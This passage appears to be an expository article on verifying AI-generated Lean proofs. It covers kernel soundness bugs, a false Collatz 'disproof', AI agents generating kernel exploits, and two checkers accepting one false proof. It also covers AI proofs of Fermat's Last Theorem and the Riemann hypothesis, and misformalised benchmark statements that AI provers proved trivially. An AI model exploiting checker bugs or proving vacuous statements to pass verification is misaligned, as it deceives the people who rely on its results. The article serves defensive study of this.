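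Issue 14576 was more serious, and it came to light through the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The conjecture states that repeating this step eventually leads to 1, whatever the starting number. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a complete Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), which appeared on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives these dates and reports that the developers had a fix within an hour.

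The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each branching point holds a list of smaller trees. To process one of these definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version. For some unusual definitions, the auxiliary version left out part of the original, so the kernel never checked that part.

Typing an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug, because Lean checks the missing part at an earlier stage. A program had to send the definition straight to the kernel. This is reassuring about the mathematics that people have already formalised in good faith, but much less so about unreviewed files from an AI system. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned on the day of the fix that the bug worked even against comparator, because the export preserved the bad definition.

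The Collatz conjecture's fame also helped people notice the bug, because a disproof would be sensational and they had good reason to examine it closely. The same bug could have "proved" a dull technical lemma in the middle of a long AI-written proof, and few people would have checked it carefully.

More fixes arrived on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with reporting one of the bugs, which he found using the company's internal models. To save time, Lean's kernel recorded which expressions it had found to be equal. If the record linked a to b and b to c, the kernel also treated a and c as equal. Equality does work that way, but the kernel's test for it sometimes misses expressions that are equal, so its answer about a and c could change from "no" to "yes" after it had compared other expressions. An OpenAI agent found two ways to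 exploit this inconsistency. They led the kernel to generate a faulty induction rule, from which a contradiction followed.

That release also fixed a bug in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel couldn't determine this, it treated the expression as not being a proposition, which switched off a safeguard. The developers corrected the test, then had to make the same correction to an old copy elsewhere in the kernel. Selsam submitted an exploit for this bug too, generated by OpenAI's models. The release also dealt with memory and arithmetic errors in the software underneath the kernel.

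The postmortem describes issue 14576 as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's logic. The August fixes also corrected code. None of these bugs gives mathematicians a reason to doubt Lean's axioms.

### When two checkers accept the same false proof

People who want more assurance than one kernel can give often run a second. For Lean, the main choice is nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand faulty proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one faulty proof in a million will pass both. Even if the real numbers are less favourable, two checkers should rarely make the same mistake by accident.

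The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted Kumar's original Collatz file because of two unrelated bugs, according to the postmortem. Nanoda checked the part of the definition that the official kernel skipped, but it failed to verify a name inside a certain kind of expression. The false proof placed an expression of that kind in the part the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean.

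The one-in-a-million calculation does not apply to someone searching for a false proof that both checkers will accept. The searcher needs a bug in each checker and a way to use both bugs in one proof. If finding a bug in either checker takes a month, finding one in each takes two months, plus the time needed to combine them. A second checker therefore adds to the searcher's work, whereas it multiplies the odds against a false proof passing by accident. AI models make this difference more important because they can search and try many combinations with little effort.

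Nobody may have searched for this combination deliberately. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models capable of finding them had recently become available. If Breitner is right, more pairs of bugs are likely to appear in the same way.

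The case also shows that one assumption in the Lean manual is worded too weakly. The stated assumption is that no single bug affects all the checkers at once. That was true here, because the official kernel and nanoda had different bugs, but the false proof still passed. Comparator's documentation gives the right condition, that at least one of the two checkers must be correct.

The postmortem concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date. This fits the Collatz case, because the repaired nanoda would have rejected the file. But less than four weeks later, the developers reported that nanoda had also accepted a false proof based on the August bug about propositions. This time the two checkers seem to have had the same flaw, even though different people wrote them.

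Lean4Lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the opposite record. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it is "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it directly from the official kernel. It had the bug behind the Collatz proof, but Lean's developers believe that it did not have the August bug that got past nanoda. The origin of a checker's code is therefore only a rough guide to which bugs it will catch. Running current versions of nanoda and Lean4Lean alongside the official kernel would probably have stopped both false proofs.

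### Patches and public tests

Lean's developers fixed the bugs quickly. In August, as a further safeguard, they also made the kernel check the induction rules it generates, which it had previously used without checking. The Lean Language Reference separates bugs that need malicious code running beside the kernel from those that survive export and can get past comparator. It says an outside checker such as nanoda gives additional protection against the second group.

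A patch protects only people who install it, and it does nothing about proofs that an older version has already accepted. Because Lean stores its proof terms, users can recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel. This takes fairly little computation. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean checkers, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. Projects that once had time to run only one checker can now run several.

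Breitner announced the Arena in January 2026. By late November it listed 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Its tests included 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones it should accept. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, which is sensible because accepting a false theorem does much more harm than rejecting a valid proof. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six.

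The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97. This is good evidence that they no longer have the bugs the tests cover, but weaker evidence about other bugs. The tests are public, so programmers can correct whatever their checkers get wrong, and a soundness bug usually involves a case no programmer has thought of. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the website records any failure by nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer. The 36 entries are also not all independent checkers. Two are versions of the official kernel, for example, and several others are variants of one another.

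Another 30 tests have no expected answer because they cover unusual cases in which, as far as anyone knows, a checker can accept or reject the proof without endangering soundness. When he announced the project, Breitner predicted in the Zulip Chat Archive that such cases would appear, and that it would be unclear whether the official kernel's behaviour was a requirement for all checkers or just a choice by its programmers. Anyone who wants to prove a checker correct must settle this, because the proof needs a specification of what a correct checker does.

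### Checkers with proofs of their own

Some developers have tried to prove that their checkers are correct. Carneiro has formalised part of Lean's type theory and proved that parts of Lean4Lean follow it. This work had already uncovered one soundness bug in 2024, but the verification was only partial and missed the bug behind the Collatz proof. Lean4Lean had the same bug because its treatment of inductive types came from the official kernel.

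Two newer checkers, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), also come with correctness proofs. In the Arena's November results, neither gave a wrong answer, though each declined to answer nine of the 247 tests, which is a safe way to fail. Verified checkers also no longer have to be very slow. Con-leche checked Mathlib in 17 minutes and con-ron in under 10, both much faster than the official kernel.

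A correctness proof for a checker typically shows that whenever the program accepts a proof term, the term obeys the formal rules of the logic. If the proof covers the whole program, it rules out the kind of error that caused the July and August bugs. It still depends on several things that it does not prove:

- **The rules.** Somebody has to write Lean's logic down formally and get it right. If the written rules leave out a condition, a checker that follows them perfectly will leave it out too.
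- **Consistency.** Showing that a program follows the rules doesn't show that the rules are consistent. That takes stronger assumptions, such as the inaccessible cardinals in Carneiro's earlier proof.
- **The checker of the correctness proof.** Some program has to check the proof that the new checker is correct, and a soundness bug in that program could let a false one through.
- **The running program.** A proof about source code does not cover the compiler, operating system or chip. For a checker written in Rust, it also needs an accurate formal account of what Rust code does.

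Running the correctness proof through independent checkers can reduce reliance on any one of them. The Arena's valid tests include a large file named con-leche, presumably an export of that checker's code and proofs, and most of the 36 checkers accept it. A single bug in the official kernel is therefore unlikely to be the only reason con-leche appears correct, although someone could still write a false proof that exploits several checkers at once.

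Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, suggested in his exchange with Wenzel that authors make their proofs readable to people as well as machines, so that a mathematician could inspect them. He offered this as an additional safeguard alongside kernels and separate checkers. It is hard to see how a person could inspect every line of a very long AI-written proof, but a person can look for things that a kernel does not check. A mathematician reading a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would look for the argument that some number never reaches 1. If the file contained no such argument, she would have good reason to doubt the proof, however many checkers had accepted it.

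## How AI systems produce machine-checked mathematics

AI systems prove theorems by working in a loop with a proof assistant. A model proposes a proof, the proof assistant reports any errors, and the model tries again until the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs, accepts one.

### The loop

Suppose the task is to prove that adding two even numbers gives an even number.

1. Someone gives the model a formal statement: for any whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. Mathlib counts a number as even if it equals some number added to itself.
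2. The model proposes a proof. It writes a as m + m and b as n + n, suggests that a + b is m + n added to itself, and asks Lean to confirm this just by unfolding definitions.
3. Lean returns an error. Unfolding definitions doesn't turn (m + m) + (n + n) into (m + n) + (m + n), because the terms need rearranging. The error message shows the equation that the model still has to prove and the facts it can use.
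4. The model revises the last step, this time calling a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. The tactic fills in the missing part of the proof term, and the kernel accepts it.

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, argues that Lean suits AI because its kernel checks proof terms without relying on their source. Readers therefore have to trust the formal statement from step 1, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the checker, but not the model.

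### From tree search to teams of agents

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, searched for proofs one tactic at a time, much as a chess program considers moves. Each tactic changes the list of goals left to prove, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. If ten tactics look plausible at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences, so AlphaProof used a neural network to guess which sequences were worth exploring.

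DeepMind trained AlphaProof's network by reinforcement learning. When the search found a proof that Lean accepted, training made the network more likely to choose similar steps in future. Because Lean checked the proofs, the system could practise on a huge number of problems without a person grading its answers. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, *Nature* published the work in November 2025.

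An olympiad problem has a short statement and a proof of a few pages, but research mathematics can need thousands of intermediate results, or lemmas, and someone has to decide what they should be. By 2026 developers were giving this job to teams of agents. Each agent is a copy of a general-purpose language model that can write whole files, run Lean, read the errors and search for useful theorems.

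The agents need a shared plan. Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University, stores the plan as a graph of theorem statements, with links showing which theorems depend on which. If theorem C follows from A and B, one agent can prove that it does while two others work on A and B. The graph needs no more trust than the agents do, because if someone adds a false lemma, the agents will fail to prove it and the main theorem will stay unfinished.

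### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 11 days, dozens of agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib. They proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The only human guidance on the mathematics was occasional short instructions from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, such as a request to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn had estimated that formalising one textbook page takes a person days or even weeks.

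The first attempts failed. Agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. Anthropic attributes the eventual success to the switch to Prove2Me. Besides the graph, the platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made compiling faster, and stored a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse the theorems. This explanation is plausible, but Peng's own group designed Prove2Me, and Anthropic did not report a controlled comparison.

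The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a check with the tool comparator confirmed that its statement matches Mathlib's. That statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Claude also had to define much harder objects for the proof, including Jacobians, which are geometric objects attached to curves. A mistake in one of these definitions could have made the proof harder to find but could not have made the final theorem false.

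The definitions matter to anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem. They matter even more when AI translates a whole reference work, because people consult it for its individual results. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* describes such a project, in which AxiomMath's agents translated about 7,654 pages of a mathematical reference work into 16 million lines of Lean. Somebody has to check that each result is stated correctly in Lean.

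Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, examined Anthropic's code for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He then asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, because these could change how Lean behaves. Buzzard read the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a harmless tactic that made proofs easier to write. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs. This kind of search could miss a trick hidden inside a proof, so the comparator check on the exported proof is stronger evidence.

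Buzzard also pointed out that the project adds nothing to the mathematics. It follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's account of Wiles's proof, and he had already estimated a 99.9 percent chance that Wiles was right. If Lean had accepted an invalid proof, the theorem would almost certainly still have been true. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier accepted proof to provide similar confidence.

### The Riemann hypothesis

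Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, at a rate that mathematicians can estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's method predicts about 78,627 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis implies that such errors stay small, however far the count goes.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ. Its input is a complex number s = a + bi, where a is called the real part and i is the square root of −1. When the real part is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at every negative even number, and these are called the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2.

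On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and a Lean library. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge had started serious work on 6 October and made the breakthrough on 15 November.

The blogger thezvi's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* includes part of Alpöge's announcement. The proof is based on an argument that Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge chose a simpler problem to imitate. Claude then worked out how to get the same effect from a long chain of transformations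 called theta lifts, and proposed the chain's length.

### Reading the formal statement

Lean's acceptance of 17 million lines shows that some formal statement follows from the axioms. Whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis depends on one line of Mathlib, part of the work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe:

`∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2`

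| Clause | Meaning | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | Take any complex number s. | The claim has to cover all of them. |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | Suppose ζ(s) = 0. | The hypothesis is only about zeros. |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Suppose s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on. | The trivial zeros do not have real part 1/2, so the statement would be false if it included them. |
| `s ≠ 1` | Suppose s is not 1. | ζ has no real value there, but Lean gives it one anyway. |
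| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Then the real part of s is 1/2. | This is Riemann's claim. |

Small details in the third clause matter. In Lean the natural numbers, written ℕ, start at 0, so n + 1 starts at 1 and the first excluded number is −2. If n could be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n. The clause would then exclude every zero, making the statement vacuous, and an AI system could prove it in a few lines.

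The fourth clause excludes 1 because a Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib's construction gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.98, which has no mathematical significance. If that value were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and without the fourth clause the formal statement would be false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Since the value isn't 0, the clause is unnecessary, but it saves readers from having to check.

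A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Its definition is longer and harder to follow, but Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, a known result that a faulty definition might well have blocked.

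An earlier formal version, by Gomes and Kontorovich of Rutgers University, instead used a related function called eta and considered only zeros whose real part lies between 0 and 1. This range excludes the trivial zeros and the point 1, so the statement needs no separate clause for either. The two functions have the same zeros in that region, so the two versions express the same conjecture, although Loeffler and Stoll did not attempt to prove this equivalence formally.

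Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote Mathlib's definition. Loeffler and Stoll published their paper more than a year before the proof, and the American Institute of Mathematics had used the definition in a list of open problems, with "sorry" where the proof should go. So nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. This provides the independence that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis found missing from program verification. The definition could still be wrong, but number theorists had plenty of time to examine it, and it is short enough to read in full.

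### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any theorem that somebody claims to have proved in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in English:

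1. Is the statement right? It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it, and they obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Comparator and a separate tool, part of the checker con-leche, both found that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
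4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers had accepted the exported proof.

The communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They noted that the checkers had read an inert export, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered. They also stressed that con-leche and con-ron come with proofs, relative to set theory, that the programs cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee covers both errors in how the programs follow Lean's rules and inconsistency in the rules themselves, but it assumes that set theory is consistent.

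Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. HeadTopics and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* give the results up to 22 November.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Rebuild the project on a machine with no network connection | An identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Lean's three standard axioms |
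| Official kernel, one file at a time | Accepted every file |
| Official kernel, complete export | Still running |
| nanoda, complete export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, complete export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4Lean, one file at a time | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on calculation steps |

The unfinished run seems inconsistent with the joint statement, which lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Someone else may already have completed that check. The discrepancy matters little for the outcome, because the same kernel had accepted every file separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

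The two sets of checks also differ in scope. The communities certified only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's five theorems include a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to ζ that mathematicians use to study primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. The proof does not settle similar conjectures about many other L-functions.

According to Xataka, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". Passing Nanoda alone would not justify that confidence, because Nanoda had accepted two false proofs earlier in the year. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have needed to exploit a flaw in every checker that accepted it, including one that its author had proved sound.

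Later efforts to shorten the proof give a different kind of evidence that it doesn't depend on a hidden contradiction. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter than the original. Datta mentions a team that got it down to about 76,000 lines. If the original had depended on a contradiction, people shortening it would probably have ended up with something tiny, like the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot.

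### Where acceptance stands

Most mathematicians who have commented publicly seem to accept the result. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent in an interview cited in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The joint statement shows that people outside Alpöge's team had reported checking whether the formal statement was the real problem, although the Hindustan Times article claims that nobody had.

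The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has been slower. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In December its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from before AI and that the institute had not decided what to do. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported that he had also called the announcement historic and expected that understanding the proof would take time.

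### A theorem without an explanation

Buzzard said in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense. Mathematicians believed the theorem within days and started reading the proof afterwards, which reverses the order that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

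Some mathematicians think this misses the purpose of the subject. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a more practical reason that Terence Tao had given in March. Mathematicians value problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. Few people expected the hypothesis to be false, so confirming it was never the main reason to want a proof.

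A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1976, Gary Miller showed that a fast test for whether a number is prime is always correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. Mathematicians have proved many other results on the same condition. If Alpöge's theorems are correct, the results that need only his version of the hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and people can use them without understanding the theta lifts in the proofs of his theorems.

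Proofs that people struggle to check are older than AI. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99 percent certain. Hales led a project to formalise the proof from 2003 to 2014.

A readable proof can be wrong, too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a 940-page attempt to prove the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and described as incomplete. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

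Explanations of Alpöge's proof have come quickly. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page account, then produced a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University worked with Claude on a 73-page account that identifies the steps it assumes. Lean does not check any of this prose, so an explanation could be wrong even though the theorem is right. Tao considers AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because its explanations tend to spend too long on trivial points and too little time on the interesting ones.

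For the Riemann hypothesis, then, the lack of understanding may last only months or years. It matters less here than for most theorems because the statement is one line long and experts had examined it in advance. When a statement is longer or less familiar, following the proof is one way mathematicians discover that it proves the wrong thing, and they can't do this if nobody can follow the proof.

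The hypothesis is also famous enough that people will spend weeks explaining it. The 29,500 theorems behind Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are unlikely to get the same attention. The Next Web reports that none of that code can enter Mathlib for now, because the library does not accept AI reviews and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written submissions. The reviewers already had about 3,000 proposed changes waiting.

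## When the formal statement is not the intended theorem

A misformalisation is a formal statement that is well formed but means something other than what was intended. Lean can accept a valid proof of one, but that proof settles a different question. Experts have vetted the one-line formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but most formal statements get far less attention, and AI systems now write many of them.

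### Ways to state the wrong theorem

Some misformalisations arise because Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `1 / 2 * 2`, which equals 1 if Lean treats the numbers as fractions but 0 if it treats them as whole numbers, because Lean discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists other examples. For whole numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 both equal 0, and "n − 1 is less than n" fails when n is 0.

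The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. `∀ x, ∃ y, y > x` means that every number has a larger one, which is true. Swapping the two gives `∃ y, ∀ x, y > x`, which means that a single number is larger than all of them and is false. A similar mistake occurred in Formal Conjectures, a repository of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems, collected by Google DeepMind and outside contributors (Firsching et al.). Erdős Problem 944 concerns whether certain graphs exist. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines between some of them. The Lean version fixed the vertices first and then required such a graph on them, but the fixed set could have just one vertex, which is too few. The corrected version lets the solver choose the vertices and the graph together.

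Contradictory assumptions make a theorem vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One problem involved the smallest period N of a repeating sequence W, and its Lean version assumed `∀ N' < N, ¬ Periodic W N'`, meaning W has no period smaller than N. But every sequence has period 0, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The assumption can never hold, so an AI system could prove any conclusion from it.

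A formal statement can lack a side condition because experts take it for granted. In Problem 58, Ben Green considers two sets, A and B, of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some member of A plus some member of B must be composite. He implicitly meant large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 up. If N is 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer is trivially no.

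The mistake can also be in a definition that the theorem uses, where someone reading only the theorem would not see it. Contributors to Formal Conjectures defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by `∀ i, Odd (f.coeff i)`. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient of 0 for each power of x above its degree, such as x² in x + 1. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been vacuous.

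Sometimes an informal problem has more than one meaning, and Lean cannot determine which one was intended. Erdős Problem 741 uses the word "density", roughly the fraction of whole numbers that a set contains in the long run. For some sets this fraction never settles on a single value, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that a Google DeepMind agent, AlphaProof Nexus, disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open.

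Firsching and colleagues classified 291 misformalisations that contributors had fixed.

| Source of the error | Fixed cases |
|---|---|
| Lean syntax, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| How Lean treats a type or operation | 103 |
| Misrepresenting the informal statement, such as dropping an assumption | 140 |
| A convention that the informal statement left unstated | 23 |
| An informal statement that had changed as people repeated it | 15 |
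| A mathematical mistake in the informal statement | 1 |

The first three rows make up 87 percent of the cases. In these cases, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translating it into Lean. Errors in the source may be more common than the table suggests, because comparing the Lean version with its source will not reveal them.

### The wrong power of n

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a lemma that was misstated in a Lean project on the prime number theorem in January 2026. The project needed a proof of an inequality, which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had translated from ordinary mathematical notation into Lean. The inequality contained n^(3/2), but Lean evaluated 3/2 as whole-number division, which gives 1, so the expression became n^1. When n is 10,000, the intended value is 1,000,000 and the Lean value is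 10,000.

The translation compiled and "looked" right, and Tao blamed himself for not reviewing it carefully enough. AlphaProof then proved the inequality very quickly. The proof was valid, but the inequality was not the intended one. A contributor pointed out the mistake and submitted a correction that repaired the statement and removed the proof. Tao approved it and opened a new task for the intended inequality.

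Tao called this a minor speedbump. He said a person proving the lemma might have noticed that it was oddly easy or oddly worded, whereas an AI tool may not. But he argued that the error would have come to light eventually, when somebody tried to use the lemma in a later proof that needed n^(3/2) and that proof failed.

He notes that his argument depends on the final theorems being stated correctly. No later proof in the project uses them, so a mistake in their statements can go unnoticed.

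### Three Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, and Formal Conjectures contains Lean versions of many of them. These Lean versions state final theorems, and people have found mistakes in several.

Erdős Problem 707 is about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. The set {1, 2, 4} is one, with differences 1, 2 and 3. It is also a perfect difference set modulo 7, because subtracting its members from each other in both directions gives every remainder from 1 to 6 exactly once. Erdős offered $1,000 for settling whether every finite Sidon set can be extended to a finite perfect difference set for some modulus v. In 2025, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a Sidon set that can't be extended this way, then learned that somebody had published a counterexample about 80 years earlier. They did not know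 Lean, so they had ChatGPT write a formal proof.

In *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025), a Lean community discussion, Lean developer Kim Morrison said there was no need to fear that the proof established the wrong theorem, because the statement was already in Formal Conjectures. Another participant then quoted the paper, in which Alexeev and Mixon reported that this Lean statement was incorrect "for a subtle reason". It allowed v to be 0. Arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary arithmetic, so an infinite set could qualify. Such a set is easy to build by taking each difference d that the set lacks in turn and adding two very large numbers that are d apart. With v = 0 allowed, every finite Sidon set can therefore be extended, which changes the answer from no to yes. Alexeev, who had failed to formalise the infinite case, asked for help in the discussion, and Bhavik Mehta posted a proof the same day.

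In Problem 728, Erdős asked about whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The sum a + b must exceed n by more than C log n, and a and b must each be larger than a fixed fraction of n. As written, the problem is trivial, because if a and b both equal n, both products are n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. The corrected version also limits how far a + b can exceed n, again to a multiple of log n, and requires the fixed fraction to be small. This is the one mathematical mistake in the table of 291 errors. Firsching and colleagues trace it to a discussion on Bloom's website and do not credit any one person with noticing it.

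*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how AI systems solved the problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Harmonic's Aristotle system. After a further exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof on 6 January. The paper calls #728 the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature. This claim makes sense only for the corrected problem, because setting a and b equal to n trivially solves the literal one.

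Alexeev used Aristotle to prove Problem 124 from its statement in Formal Conjectures. That statement included an unintended assumption, which weakened the theorem by restricting the cases it covered. Aristotle's proof never used the assumption, so the same argument works without it.

These were not isolated cases. The AI prover in *h1* (2026) solved eight targets from Formal Conjectures, two of which needed corrected statements first.

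### How often statements are wrong

Researchers have used miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, to compare AI provers since 2021. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), about 40 percent of its formal statements contained an error, and most of the problems had been simplified. In a typical example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the original problem requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version requires only the inequality. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports at least three International Mathematical Olympiad problems whose miniF2F versions are weaker than the originals or don't match them. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) notes that people were still finding unprovable statements in miniF2F four years after its release.

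Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. When a checker finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the divisor is not zero and issues a warning if it can't. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of a serious fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. These counts can't be read as error rates, because many of the 13 versions share problems, some warnings are false alarms, and the checkers miss statements that are sensible but different from the ones intended. On the problems that the researchers corrected, the faults had raised some provers' scores and lowered others, since a misformalisation can make a problem easier or impossible.

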